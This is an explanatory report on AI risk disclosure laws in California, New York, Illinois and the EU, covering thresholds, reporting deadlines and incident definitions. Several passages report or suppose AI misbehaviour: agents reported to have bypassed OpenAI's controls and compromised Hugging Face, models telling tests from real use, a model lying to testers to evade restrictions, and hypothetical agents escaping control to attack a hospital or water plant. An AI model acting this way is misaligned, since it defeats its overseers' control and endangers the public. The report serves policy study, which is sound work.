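# Risk Disclosure Requirements for AI Developers: What They Must Report About Harm to Research and Society, and How to Make It Understandable

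## What it means to require AI developers to disclose risks

Risk disclosure laws for AI require the companies that build the most capable AI models to document how those models could cause serious harm and to share this information with regulators, business customers or the public. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2024. The three American laws apply to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and to the frontier developers that train them. They place the heaviest duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. Brookings estimated in *What is California’s AI safety law?* that the California law covers about five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

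A developer usually knows far more about a model than anyone outside the company does. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), testers at several companies in 2025 could not rule out that new models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons, and the companies released the models with additional safeguards. A user could not learn this from the text box in their browser. A public-health official in the United States could learn only what the companies chose to publish or share. People who never used the models, but who would have suffered in an attack, had no particular reason to know about the concern.

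A duty to disclose also covers only what a developer knows, unless the law requires the developer to look for risks. In July 2026 OpenAI said that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. In a letter to OpenAI that August, sent on behalf of several states, the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026) complained that the company had never confirmed that its "secure and isolated" testing environment was in fact secure or isolated. More generally, Bengio and colleagues write that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so developers can miss a dangerous ability before release.

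### What a disclosure regime is, and what it is not

A disclosure regime is a set of legal rules that specify who must report what, to whom, and by when, and the penalty for failing to. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, for example, a large frontier developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk on its public website no later than the release of a new frontier model. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In the American state laws, catastrophic risk means a risk of mass casualties or very large property damage through a short list of routes, such as help with a biological weapon. The rules need both a deadline and a penalty because a company could otherwise publish after millions of people had started using the model, or choose not to publish at all.

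A risk disclosure covers a whole model and concerns people who may never have dealt with it, whereas some other AI disclosure rules cover a single output or decision. A label on a synthetic photograph shows viewers that a machine made it, but not whether the model could help somebody attack a power grid. Rules on explaining automated decisions help a loan applicant find out why a bank's software refused them.

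Under a licensing system, a company needs an official's permission before it releases a product. Under a disclosure regime, the company decides for itself, and can publish an alarming report and release the model the same day, provided no other law stops it. New York and Illinois bar large frontier developers from operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This is closer to registration than licensing, because the statement need only list the company's names, addresses, principal owners and contact people, and officials collect it without judging whether the model is safe. A US Senate draft from September 2026 went much further. Its negotiators wanted federal power to keep unsafe models off the market, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

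Liability comes after harm, when a court decides whether a company must pay for it or change its conduct. Brookings presents California's law as an alternative to relying on either prior approval or liability alone. Disclosure and liability can also work together. The New York and Illinois statutes add to a company's duties under other laws, so filing every required document does not shield a company from liability under those laws. Neither statute gives private people a right to sue over a missing or false report. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 15 November 2026. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office alleges that the company "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Much of that allegation is about conduct, which the company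 could not defend just by showing that it had filed every required document.

People easily confuse disclosure with a duty of care, which obliges a company to take reasonable precautions whether or not it tells anybody about them. New York's legislature moved from a duty of care towards disclosure. The bill it passed in 2025, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *California's SB 53*, would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". In 2026, lawmakers repealed that version and replaced it with a text close to California's, without the prohibition. They still express a hope at the start of the new text that developers will take "due care", but its operative sections leave the choice of precautions largely to the company.

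Even so, the American laws go somewhat beyond disclosure. A large developer must follow its published safety plan or face a penalty. Brookings says that California's standard for catastrophic risk creates a duty of care that regulators and courts can evaluate, but this seems too strong because each company writes its own plan. A court would mostly check whether the company did what it promised, and a company that promised little would have little to comply with. A true duty of care would let the court ask what a careful developer would have done.

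### Who reads the disclosures, and in what form

Three audiences need different things from a disclosure. Regulators need enough detail to investigate, and they need it early enough to act. They can also receive information that would be dangerous or commercially damaging to publish. Businesses that build products on someone else's model need to know where it fails. A firm that sells note-taking software to hospitals, for example, cannot inspect the underlying model's training, but it will have to answer to the hospitals when the notes are wrong. The public needs enough information to decide whether to use a model and whether to support stricter rules.

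Laws differ in what information they give each of these readers. The EU's AI Act entitles downstream businesses to technical documentation. The American state laws have no separate channel for these businesses, so they get the same information as the public. Brookings notes that California makes companies publish their safety plans, while the EU has companies submit them privately to regulators. In New York and Illinois, large developers also send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use only internally.

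Four kinds of document recur in the laws and in company practice.

| Document | Subject | When the developer produces it | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | One model: its abilities, tests, limits and safeguards | At release, by custom | Businesses, researchers, the public |
| Safety framework | The company's method for assessing and reducing severe risks | Ahead of any one release, with regular reviews | The public and regulators |
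| Transparency report | One model, with contents fixed by law | At or before release | The public and businesses |
| Incident report | One event in which a model caused harm or escaped control | Within hours or days of discovery | Regulators |

To judge a release, a reader needs at least two of these documents. The safety framework (a "frontier AI framework" in the American statutes) states what the company promised to test for and what it would do about a bad result. The transparency report describes what happened when the company applied that framework to a particular model. In practice, the system card and the transparency report are often one document. New York and Illinois both accept a system card, or the older and shorter model card, in place of a separate report if it contains the required information. This avoids duplicate work, but the legally required facts may be hard to find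 in a long technical document.

Incident reports are mostly kept from the public. New York and Illinois exempt them from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly reports that begin in 2028 and 2029 respectively.

### From voluntary practice to law

Developers wrote documents of this kind well before any legislature required them. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that every trained model come with a short "model card" stating its intended uses and how well it performed for different groups of people. They mainly worried that a model might work well on average but badly for some users. Developers added mass-casualty risks to the documents later, as models became more general.

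Governments then began to obtain commitments from AI companies. At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risk intolerable. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. They note that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were starting to make some practices legally required.

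California's legislature had already passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the bill would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down completely, put safety measures in place before training began, undergo yearly independent audits and report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones. Critics said the shutdown requirement was technically infeasible and would hinder open-source development. Newsom asked for an approach based on stronger evidence. The veto led to a working group, whose recommendations included protections for whistleblowers.

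The successor bill, SB 53, kept the reporting duties and dropped most of the rest. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley, in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), describes it as the first state law to require standardised safety disclosures from frontier developers. In February, Fortune (2026) reported a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI had broken the law when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that by August the company was asking the state for additional rules, following security incidents of its own.

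New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it. She signed the revised text on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) quotes Hochul's objection that the original imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". In its reasons for acting, the legislature concedes that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but says that not all developers provide consistent and sufficient information. It therefore calls for "mandatory, standardized, and objective disclosures". On this reasoning, a statute helps mainly by letting outsiders compare companies and by preventing a company from quietly ending its reporting.

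Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026 (WGLT, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but developers' duties to publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor start a year later, on 1 January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* restores the yearly independent audit and the 72-hour limit for reporting incidents, both of which California had given up along with SB 1047. New York also adopted the 72-hour limit. The narrowing of 2025 therefore did not last everywhere, although neither state revived the compulsory shutdown mechanism.

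The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, earlier than any of the state laws, and covers far more than frontier models. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act as adopted gave the European Commission power to enforce them from 2 August 2026. A Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, details these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, and companies that sign can use it to demonstrate compliance, but the Act's duties apply whether or not they sign. For the most capable models, the Act's central term is systemic risk, which is broader than catastrophic risk in the American sense and includes some harms to society and to fundamental rights.

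### No general duty in federal law

The United States has no general federal duty of this kind. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found that, as of mid-September, no broad rule required developers to publicly disclose dangerous behaviour, alarming new abilities or deception by a model that had not yet caused concrete harm. AI companies are subject to several older rules that also apply to other companies. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors. All fifty states have laws on notifying people whose personal data has leaked, and the Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its products.

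Each of those rules applies only when its own trigger is met. Suppose testers catch a model lying to them to avoid its restrictions, and the model is never used outside the laboratory. No personal data has leaked, no customer has lost anything, and investors may have no reason to care. The developer may have no clear federal obligation to tell the public, even though other developers and safety officials would most want to hear about this sort of finding.

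Several proposals have come before Congress. One bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, which Law360 covered in *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, would make large developers address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws aimed at AI model development. The September Senate draft, which includes a duty of care, would also override state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), argues that the three states have in effect already created a national standard, because developers are unlikely to run a different safety programme for each state. That is probably right while the state laws stand, but either federal draft could displace them.

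Any legislature that writes disclosure rules has to settle much the same questions. It must decide what developers report, when, and to whom, as well as which harms count and how far ahead developers must look when judging which harms are foreseeable. It needs to consider research separately, because published work can harm society and AI can harm research itself. Someone also has to be able to check whether a disclosure is true, even though the developer holds most of the evidence and may have good reasons to keep some of it secret. The legislature must decide how much secrecy to allow and how to make reports understandable to people without technical training. The hardest question is whether disclosure rules lead developers to act more safely.

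## What developers must report, when and to whom

Whether a company must report anything under the American state laws depends first on how much computing power it has used. The California statute, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full, sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material change, so a company cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one long run into several shorter ones. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, which may be months before it has a model to release. It must also have used, or plan to use, that much computing power itself. A start-up that downloads another company's frontier model and trains it a little further therefore seems to fall outside the law, although the wording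 is somewhat ambiguous.

A frontier developer has heavier duties if it is "large", meaning that it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A small laboratory that belongs to a very big company therefore counts as large. Investment is not revenue, so a laboratory that has raised billions of dollars but sells very little does not. New York's legislature first defined large developers by computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the 2026 amendment replaced that test with the revenue test, which narrowed the group of companies with the heavier duties.

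The public duties mostly begin when a developer deploys a model, that is, makes it available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Lending a model to outside testers or using it inside the company, however widely, does not count as deployment. The laws cover internal use separately.

### California's SB 53, step by step

Large developers start with the safety framework. They must write it, publish it on their website, put it into practice and comply with it. The statute lists ten matters for the framework to describe. Half of them concern the handling of a dangerous model:

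- the thresholds at which the company would judge that a model's abilities could lead to a catastrophe
- the precautions it applies after such an assessment
- how it reviews both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it manages the risks of its own internal use, including the risk that a model gets round the company's oversight

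The others are the company's use of national and international standards, its internal governance, its response to incidents, its criteria for updating the framework, and its security for unreleased model weights, which are the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

California requires a company only to describe how it approaches each of these, without setting thresholds or naming tests the company must run. The company must review its framework at least once a year. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. In principle, a company could weaken a safeguard, release a model under the weaker rule a week later, and explain the change publicly afterward.

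Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when or before it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. A developer below the revenue threshold need only give its website, a way for people to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. None of these items concerns the harm the model might do, so a developer with $400 million in revenue could release a model that had alarmed its own testers and fully meet this duty without disclosing their concerns.

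Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, state how much outside evaluators were involved, and describe what else they did to follow the framework. The law sets no length or level of detail for the summaries.

Large developers must also send the California Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. They must do this every three months unless they notify the office in writing of another "reasonable schedule." These summaries matter because a company may use its most capable model for months before anyone outside can buy access to it.

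All frontier developers, large or not, must report incidents. A developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, which may be the police. The state's reporting form has fields for the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports. The office can pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but it will publish only anonymised totals, in yearly reports from 1 January 2027.

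The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. It also covers loss of control of a model and unauthorised access to model weights, if either results in death or bodily injury. Finally, it covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a foreign intelligence service stole a frontier model's weights, the developer would therefore not have to report the theft to the state unless someone died or was injured. The whistleblower part of the statute uses a wider definition, which includes thefts of weights that cause property damage, but the duty to report follows the narrower one.

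Under California's SB 53, only the state attorney general can sue for civil penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The penalties apply only to large developers, and they cover missing or deficient documents, unreported incidents, false or misleading statements, and failure to follow the company's own framework. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports and report incidents, but the law sets no civil penalty for failing to do so. The New York and Illinois statutes have the same gap.

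### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act copies most of SB 53 but shortens the deadline for incident reports from 15 days to 72 hours. Developers report to a dedicated office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The 72 hours begin when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. Without the second condition, a company could postpone its deadline by investigating slowly. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not define discovery.

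Some of the wording is also stricter. The framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each of the ten matters. A developer needs the office's agreement to send its internal-use summaries on any schedule other than quarterly. Large developers must renew their registration every two years, or sooner if ownership of the model or another reported fact changes, and the office can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to file. Large developers also share the office's running costs. The Act exempts accredited universities in the state when they do academic research on AI models.

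The New York office's power to make rules may turn out to be the most important difference from California. The New York State Senate text lets the office consider further reporting or publication requirements, such as requiring developers to report on the aftermath of an incident or send the office each safety framework. In California, new duties would need a new statute, although the Office of Emergency Services can recognise equivalent federal rules and the state's Department of Technology can recommend new definitions.

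Illinois requires developers to report incidents to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general within 72 hours. Large developers must renew their registration every year. The risk summaries in their transparency reports must be machine-readable, which should help outsiders compare companies' claims. The largest addition is the yearly independent audit. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving the report. The maximum penalties match New York's, and failure to hire an auditor counts as a violation.

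Law firms disagree about when the Illinois duties begin. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, which predates the governor's signature, gives 1 January 2028 as the start date for both transparency reporting and audits. In the Illinois General Assembly text, that date applies to the framework and the audit. The passage on transparency reports has no start date of its own, so it takes effect with the rest of the Act on 1 January 2027. A late amendment does not seem to explain the difference, because LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists no changes by the House.

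In 2027, large developers in Illinois must summarise the risk assessments they made under their safety framework, a year before the state requires them to have a framework. In practice, they can use the one they already publish for California.

Lawyers also differ on how much trouble the three laws cause together. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state rules. Latham & Watkins (2026), in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, say that developers who already comply in California and New York will need no significant new spending to comply in Illinois for more than a year. The text of the laws supports the second view, at least until the audits begin. A company can publish one framework and one transparency report for all three states, and if it files every incident report within the 72-hour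 deadline, it will also meet California's deadline.

### The European Union's documents and deadlines

The EU's rules apply to many more models. Article 53 of the AI Act covers every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. It has no revenue threshold. The Code of Practice specifies the documents and deadlines for both articles.

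Under Article 53, a developer must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), which cites the Commission's announcement. The developer must also keep technical documentation, and signatories of the Code use a standard Model Documentation Form. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) lists the form's contents, which include the model's name, version, release date, architecture, size, licence and approved uses, and the software and hardware it depends on. The form also records how the developer trained the model, on what data, and with how much computing power and energy. The developer must keep the form for at least ten years after the model's release.

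The Code encourages companies to publish this form, but the public has no right to see it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can request it. Businesses that build products on the model can request the information they need, and the developer normally has 14 days to supply it. A company that makes hospital note-taking software, for example, could ask which uses the developer has approved and what kinds of data it has trained the model on. Free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

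*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) also requires a safety framework for models with systemic risk, and its version is more demanding than the American one. A signatory must define tiers of risk and justify its criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. It must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached, which no state law requires. The company must finalize the framework at least two weeks before it puts the model on the market, and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finalizing it.

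The Safety and Security Model Report is the counterpart of the American transparency report, but it goes to the regulator and contains far more. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the developer must justify in detail why it considers the model's risks acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. It must also submit all test results that bear on the risks, explain how it ran and scored the tests, and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Because the samples are random, officials can see how the model ordinarily behaved as well as the cases the company chose to describe. The developer must also include any available reports from outside evaluators and its plans for developing the model over the next six months.

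A company must give the AI Office the report by the time the model goes on the market. If the office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can deliver the full version up to 15 business days late, provided that it sends an interim report with its justification without delay. The company must update the report when something materially undermines the justification, and at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. The public may get less than it does in California, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

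Article 55 also requires these developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office. The European Commission (2025), in draft guidance, separates this duty from the incident rules for high-risk AI systems, which fall under another article. The Code sets deadlines that depend on the harm:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
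- ten days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of legal obligations that protect fundamental rights

Each period starts when the developer knows or reasonably suspects that its model led to the harm. Developers have more time to report a death than a break-in, presumably because the drafters gave the shortest deadlines to events that can spread while officials wait. The first report describes the events, the harm, the people affected, the developer's response, and any action the developer recommends to the authorities. Until the incident is resolved, the developer must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report analyzing the causes is due within 60 days of the resolution. The American states require only one report, which the developer may amend.

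Models already on the market when these duties began, in August 2025, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It can also demand documents and order corrective measures (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai). The Commission has opened separate channels for complaints from the public, complaints from downstream businesses, and confidential reports from whistleblowers.

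The EU may not have enough staff to use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code had called for 100 in the AI Office's safety unit. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler takes this as a sign of active enforcement in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. The duty to report incidents already applied then, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it.

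### One release under all four regimes

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027, a company with revenue of $2 billion in 2026 releases a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. That is three times the state threshold and thirty times the European one. The company counts as large in all three states and has signed the EU Code. At noon on 1 April, it learns that an agent running on the model has escaped the company's control and broken into a Belgian hospital's network, and that a patient has died as a result. The hospital restores its systems the same day.

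| Latest date | Document | Recipient | Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Safety framework in final form, with an unredacted copy within five business days | AI Office | EU |
| Before release | Safety framework | Public | California, New York |
| Before release | Registration (the "disclosure statement") | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency | New York, Illinois |
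| 1 March 2027 | Transparency report with risk summaries | Public | California, New York, Illinois |
| 1 March 2027 | Safety and Security Model Report | AI Office | EU |
| 1 March 2027 | Summary of training content | Public | EU |
| 1 March 2027 | Model Documentation Form, ready for requests | AI Office and downstream businesses | EU |
| Noon, 2 April 2027 | Warning, if the agent still puts lives at risk | Police or another suitable authority | California, New York, Illinois |
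| Noon, 4 April 2027 | Incident report | New York's Department of Financial Services; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | New York, Illinois |
| 6 April 2027 | First incident report | AI Office | EU |
| 16 April 2027 | Incident report | Office of Emergency Services | California |
| Every three months | Summary of risks from internal use | The same three state agencies | California, New York, Illinois |
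| From 2028 | Safety framework and yearly audit | Public; Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | Illinois |

The EU Code gives a company five days to report the break-in and ten days to report the death, so a company that reports them together must file by 6 April. California, which wrote the first of the state laws, could receive its report twelve days after New York and Illinois receive theirs.

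Small changes in the facts would change this list. If the hospital could not restore its systems, the company might have only until 3 April to report under the EU's two-day rule. If the patient had come to no harm, the company would still have to report in the EU because of the break-in. But it would have to report to the three states only if the damage was catastrophic, or if the agent had deceived the company to get around its controls and in doing so shown a materially greater catastrophic risk. Similarly, OpenAI's agents bypassed its controls in the Hugging Face intrusion, but OpenAI's duty to report this in California would depend on whether the agents used deception and whether OpenAI had designed the test to provoke it.

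If the company filed no incident reports, each of the three states could seek up to $1 million for a first violation. Together they could seek up to $3 million, or 0.15% of the company's revenue. The EU's maximum fine would be 3% of revenue, or $60 million.

### How the thresholds treat a small but dangerous model

Suppose a start-up trains a model with 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the American threshold. It keeps the cost down through distillation, which means training on the answers of a much larger model. Its testers find that the model can guide a novice through making a dangerous pathogen.

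The start-up does not have to report anything to California, because the statute counts the computing power used to train and modify a model and does not mention the power somebody else used for the larger model it learned from. SB 53 encourages frontier developers to report incidents with smaller models, but the start-up is not a frontier developer. Even above the threshold, a specialised biology model could be exempt because the law covers only models with broad training data and general uses. New York and Illinois use the same definitions. In the EU, the start-up would have to produce the Article 53 documents. The Article 55 duties would apply only if the Commission designated the model as a systemic risk, which the AI Act allows it to do below the 10^25 threshold.

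California's legislature acknowledged in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. It also told the Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply to it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

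Computing power does well on the first two counts. A company knows its computing budget before training starts, whereas it learns what a model can do only by testing it. If the law applied only to models with proven dangerous abilities, a company could avoid it by not testing for them. But the computing power needed for a given ability tends to fall as methods improve, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models as capable as those it once covered.

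A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs of the EU Code wrote their safety chapter for about five to 15 companies. They warned that the 10^25 threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, many of them well behind the most advanced. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, to let developers contest the presumption quickly, or to explore tests based on what models can do.

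Computing power seems a sensible way to decide which companies must test their models, but a poor measure of which models are dangerous. A legislature could keep using it to decide who must test, and also require developers of any size to report certain dangerous abilities once they know of them. That would cover the start-up in this example, though it would still miss developers who never test. The revenue threshold is harder to defend for models above 10^26 operations, because a company that can pay for training at that scale can probably also afford to summarise its own risk assessments.

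### What Congress might add

Several proposals for federal reporting duties are pending, including the draft Great American AI Act and the FRONTIER Act. The state laws already allow for a federal system. California and New York can each recognise a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least roughly as strict as their own. A developer could then comply by following the federal rule, though New York would still require copies of the reports. In Illinois, complying with a federal rule would satisfy the whole Act, but only if that rule also required independent audits. Latham & Watkins notes that an executive order in June 2026 created a voluntary federal review of new frontier models. That review would have to become much more demanding to meet the Illinois conditions.

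Congress could also override the state laws, as the House draft of June 2026 would for three years. The draft includes a general duty to disclose catastrophic risks but doesn't specify most of the details that the state laws do. The 72-hour deadline, the quarterly summaries on internal use and the Illinois audit could lapse during those three years unless the federal law replaced them.

The bill on dangerous behaviour would cover many attempts to evade human oversight that fall outside the states' narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

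In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, proposed that developers disclose the role of AI in building new models. The public reports that states require hardly cover this, because developers publish them when they deploy a model. A model could write code and run experiments for its successor for months before the company released either. The quarterly summaries might mention this work if the company had assessed it as a catastrophic risk, but only state officials would read them. In the EU, the Model Report already covers how the developer has used a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use AI in the model's further development. American companies that have signed the Code would therefore already have much of this information.

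## Which harms count, and when a harm is foreseeable

Legislators can require developers to report hazards, risks, incidents or impacts, and their choice affects what officials learn and how early. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, such as a model's ability to find flaws in software. A risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, as Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines it. An incident is an event that has already happened. An impact is a consequence for people, institutions or the environment.

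Suppose a developer's coding agent can find unknown flaws in the software that controls water treatment plants. A copy of the agent breaks into a plant, but an operator notices and shuts it out before anyone loses water.

| What the law asks for | What the developer reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards | In tests, the agent finds flaws in the control software | During testing |
| Risks | The chance that the agent will cut off a water supply, and how many homes would lose water | Before release |
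| Incidents | The October break-in | Within days |
| Impacts | Nothing, because no home lost water | Never |

Reports of hazards would give officials the earliest warning, but many would concern abilities that never hurt anyone. Officials would hear about impacts last, although these are the easiest to verify.

California's SB 53 requires developers to describe risks in their safety frameworks and transparency reports, but mostly impacts in their incident reports. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm. The developer in the example would therefore not have to report the break-in to California, unless the agent had also deceived the developer in a way that met the conditions of the fourth kind.

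The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's Code of Practice, requires a company to consider near misses when it lists its risks, including near misses involving similar models. A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. The company must also review its safety framework if near misses suggest that a model's risks are unacceptable. A near miss at one company should therefore prompt its competitors to re-examine their own models, if they hear about it.

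The Code also requires an estimate of each risk, which can be a word such as "moderate", a position on a grid, or a pair of ranges. If the developer of the coding agent put the yearly chance of a serious disruption at 0.1% to 1%, and the damage at €2 billion to €10 billion, the expected loss would be between €2 million and €100 million a year. Although the upper figure is fifty times the lower one, a regulator could ask which assumptions produced each, which is harder to do with the word "moderate".

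### Catastrophic risk and systemic risk

California's definition of catastrophic risk has five parts, and a risk must satisfy all of them:

- The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of the model would materially contribute to the harm.
- The harm would be death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
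- The harm would arise from a single incident, a condition that *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* includes in its summary of the law.
- The model would cause it through a listed route. It would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

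A committee analysis for the California Assembly (2025) lists several exclusions. A developer need not count harm from information that is already publicly accessible in much the same form, but it cannot excuse a dangerous answer because a competitor's general-purpose model gives the same one. It also need not count lawful activity by the federal government, or harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share value is not property damage, so if an agent forged an announcement that cut a company's market value by $20 billion, the loss would not count towards the $1 billion threshold.

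Lawmakers have changed the harm thresholds during drafting. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, earlier American bills used a threshold of 100 deaths, which California lowered to 50 in the final text of SB 53. New York and Illinois followed. The vetoed SB 1047 set its property damage threshold at $500 million and also covered other grave harms to public safety, which the later laws dropped.

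The EU AI Act defines systemic risk without setting a minimum number of deaths. The risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, be able to spread at scale, and have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from the models' reach or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

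The Code treats some of these harms more strictly than others. Every signatory must assess four risks: mass-casualty weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, which means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For other harms, including most harms to rights, the company must search for possible risks and decide for itself whether any is systemic. As CSIS concludes, the EU covers more risks and a wider set of harms than any state does, but a European developer still has considerable discretion over whether harm to rights appears in its report.

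| Possible harm | Catastrophic risk in the American states? | Systemic risk in the EU? |
|---|---|---|
| A novice uses a model's expert help to release a toxin that kills 60 people | Yes | Yes |
| An unsupervised agent's cyberattack does $900 million of damage and injures nobody | No, the damage is too small | Probably, as a cyberattack |
| A model writes personalised messages that mislead millions of voters | No, it is not a listed route | Yes, as harmful manipulation |
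| Hiring tools built on one model reject older applicants across Europe | No, it is not a listed route | Only if the developer finds a systemic risk to rights |

### Sixty deaths at once and sixty separate deaths

An AI model could contribute to the deaths of 60 patients if an agent running on it, working without human oversight, attacked a hospital network one night. It would also contribute to 60 deaths if chatbots running on it gave 60 people the same wrong dose of a heart drug over a year, and each of them died at home.

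Under the American laws, a foreseeable risk of the hospital attack would be a catastrophic risk, but a foreseeable risk of the drug deaths would not. The deaths do not arise from a single incident, and bad medical advice is not one of the routes to harm that the laws list. The second reason would exclude the risk even if all 60 people took the wrong dose on the same afternoon.

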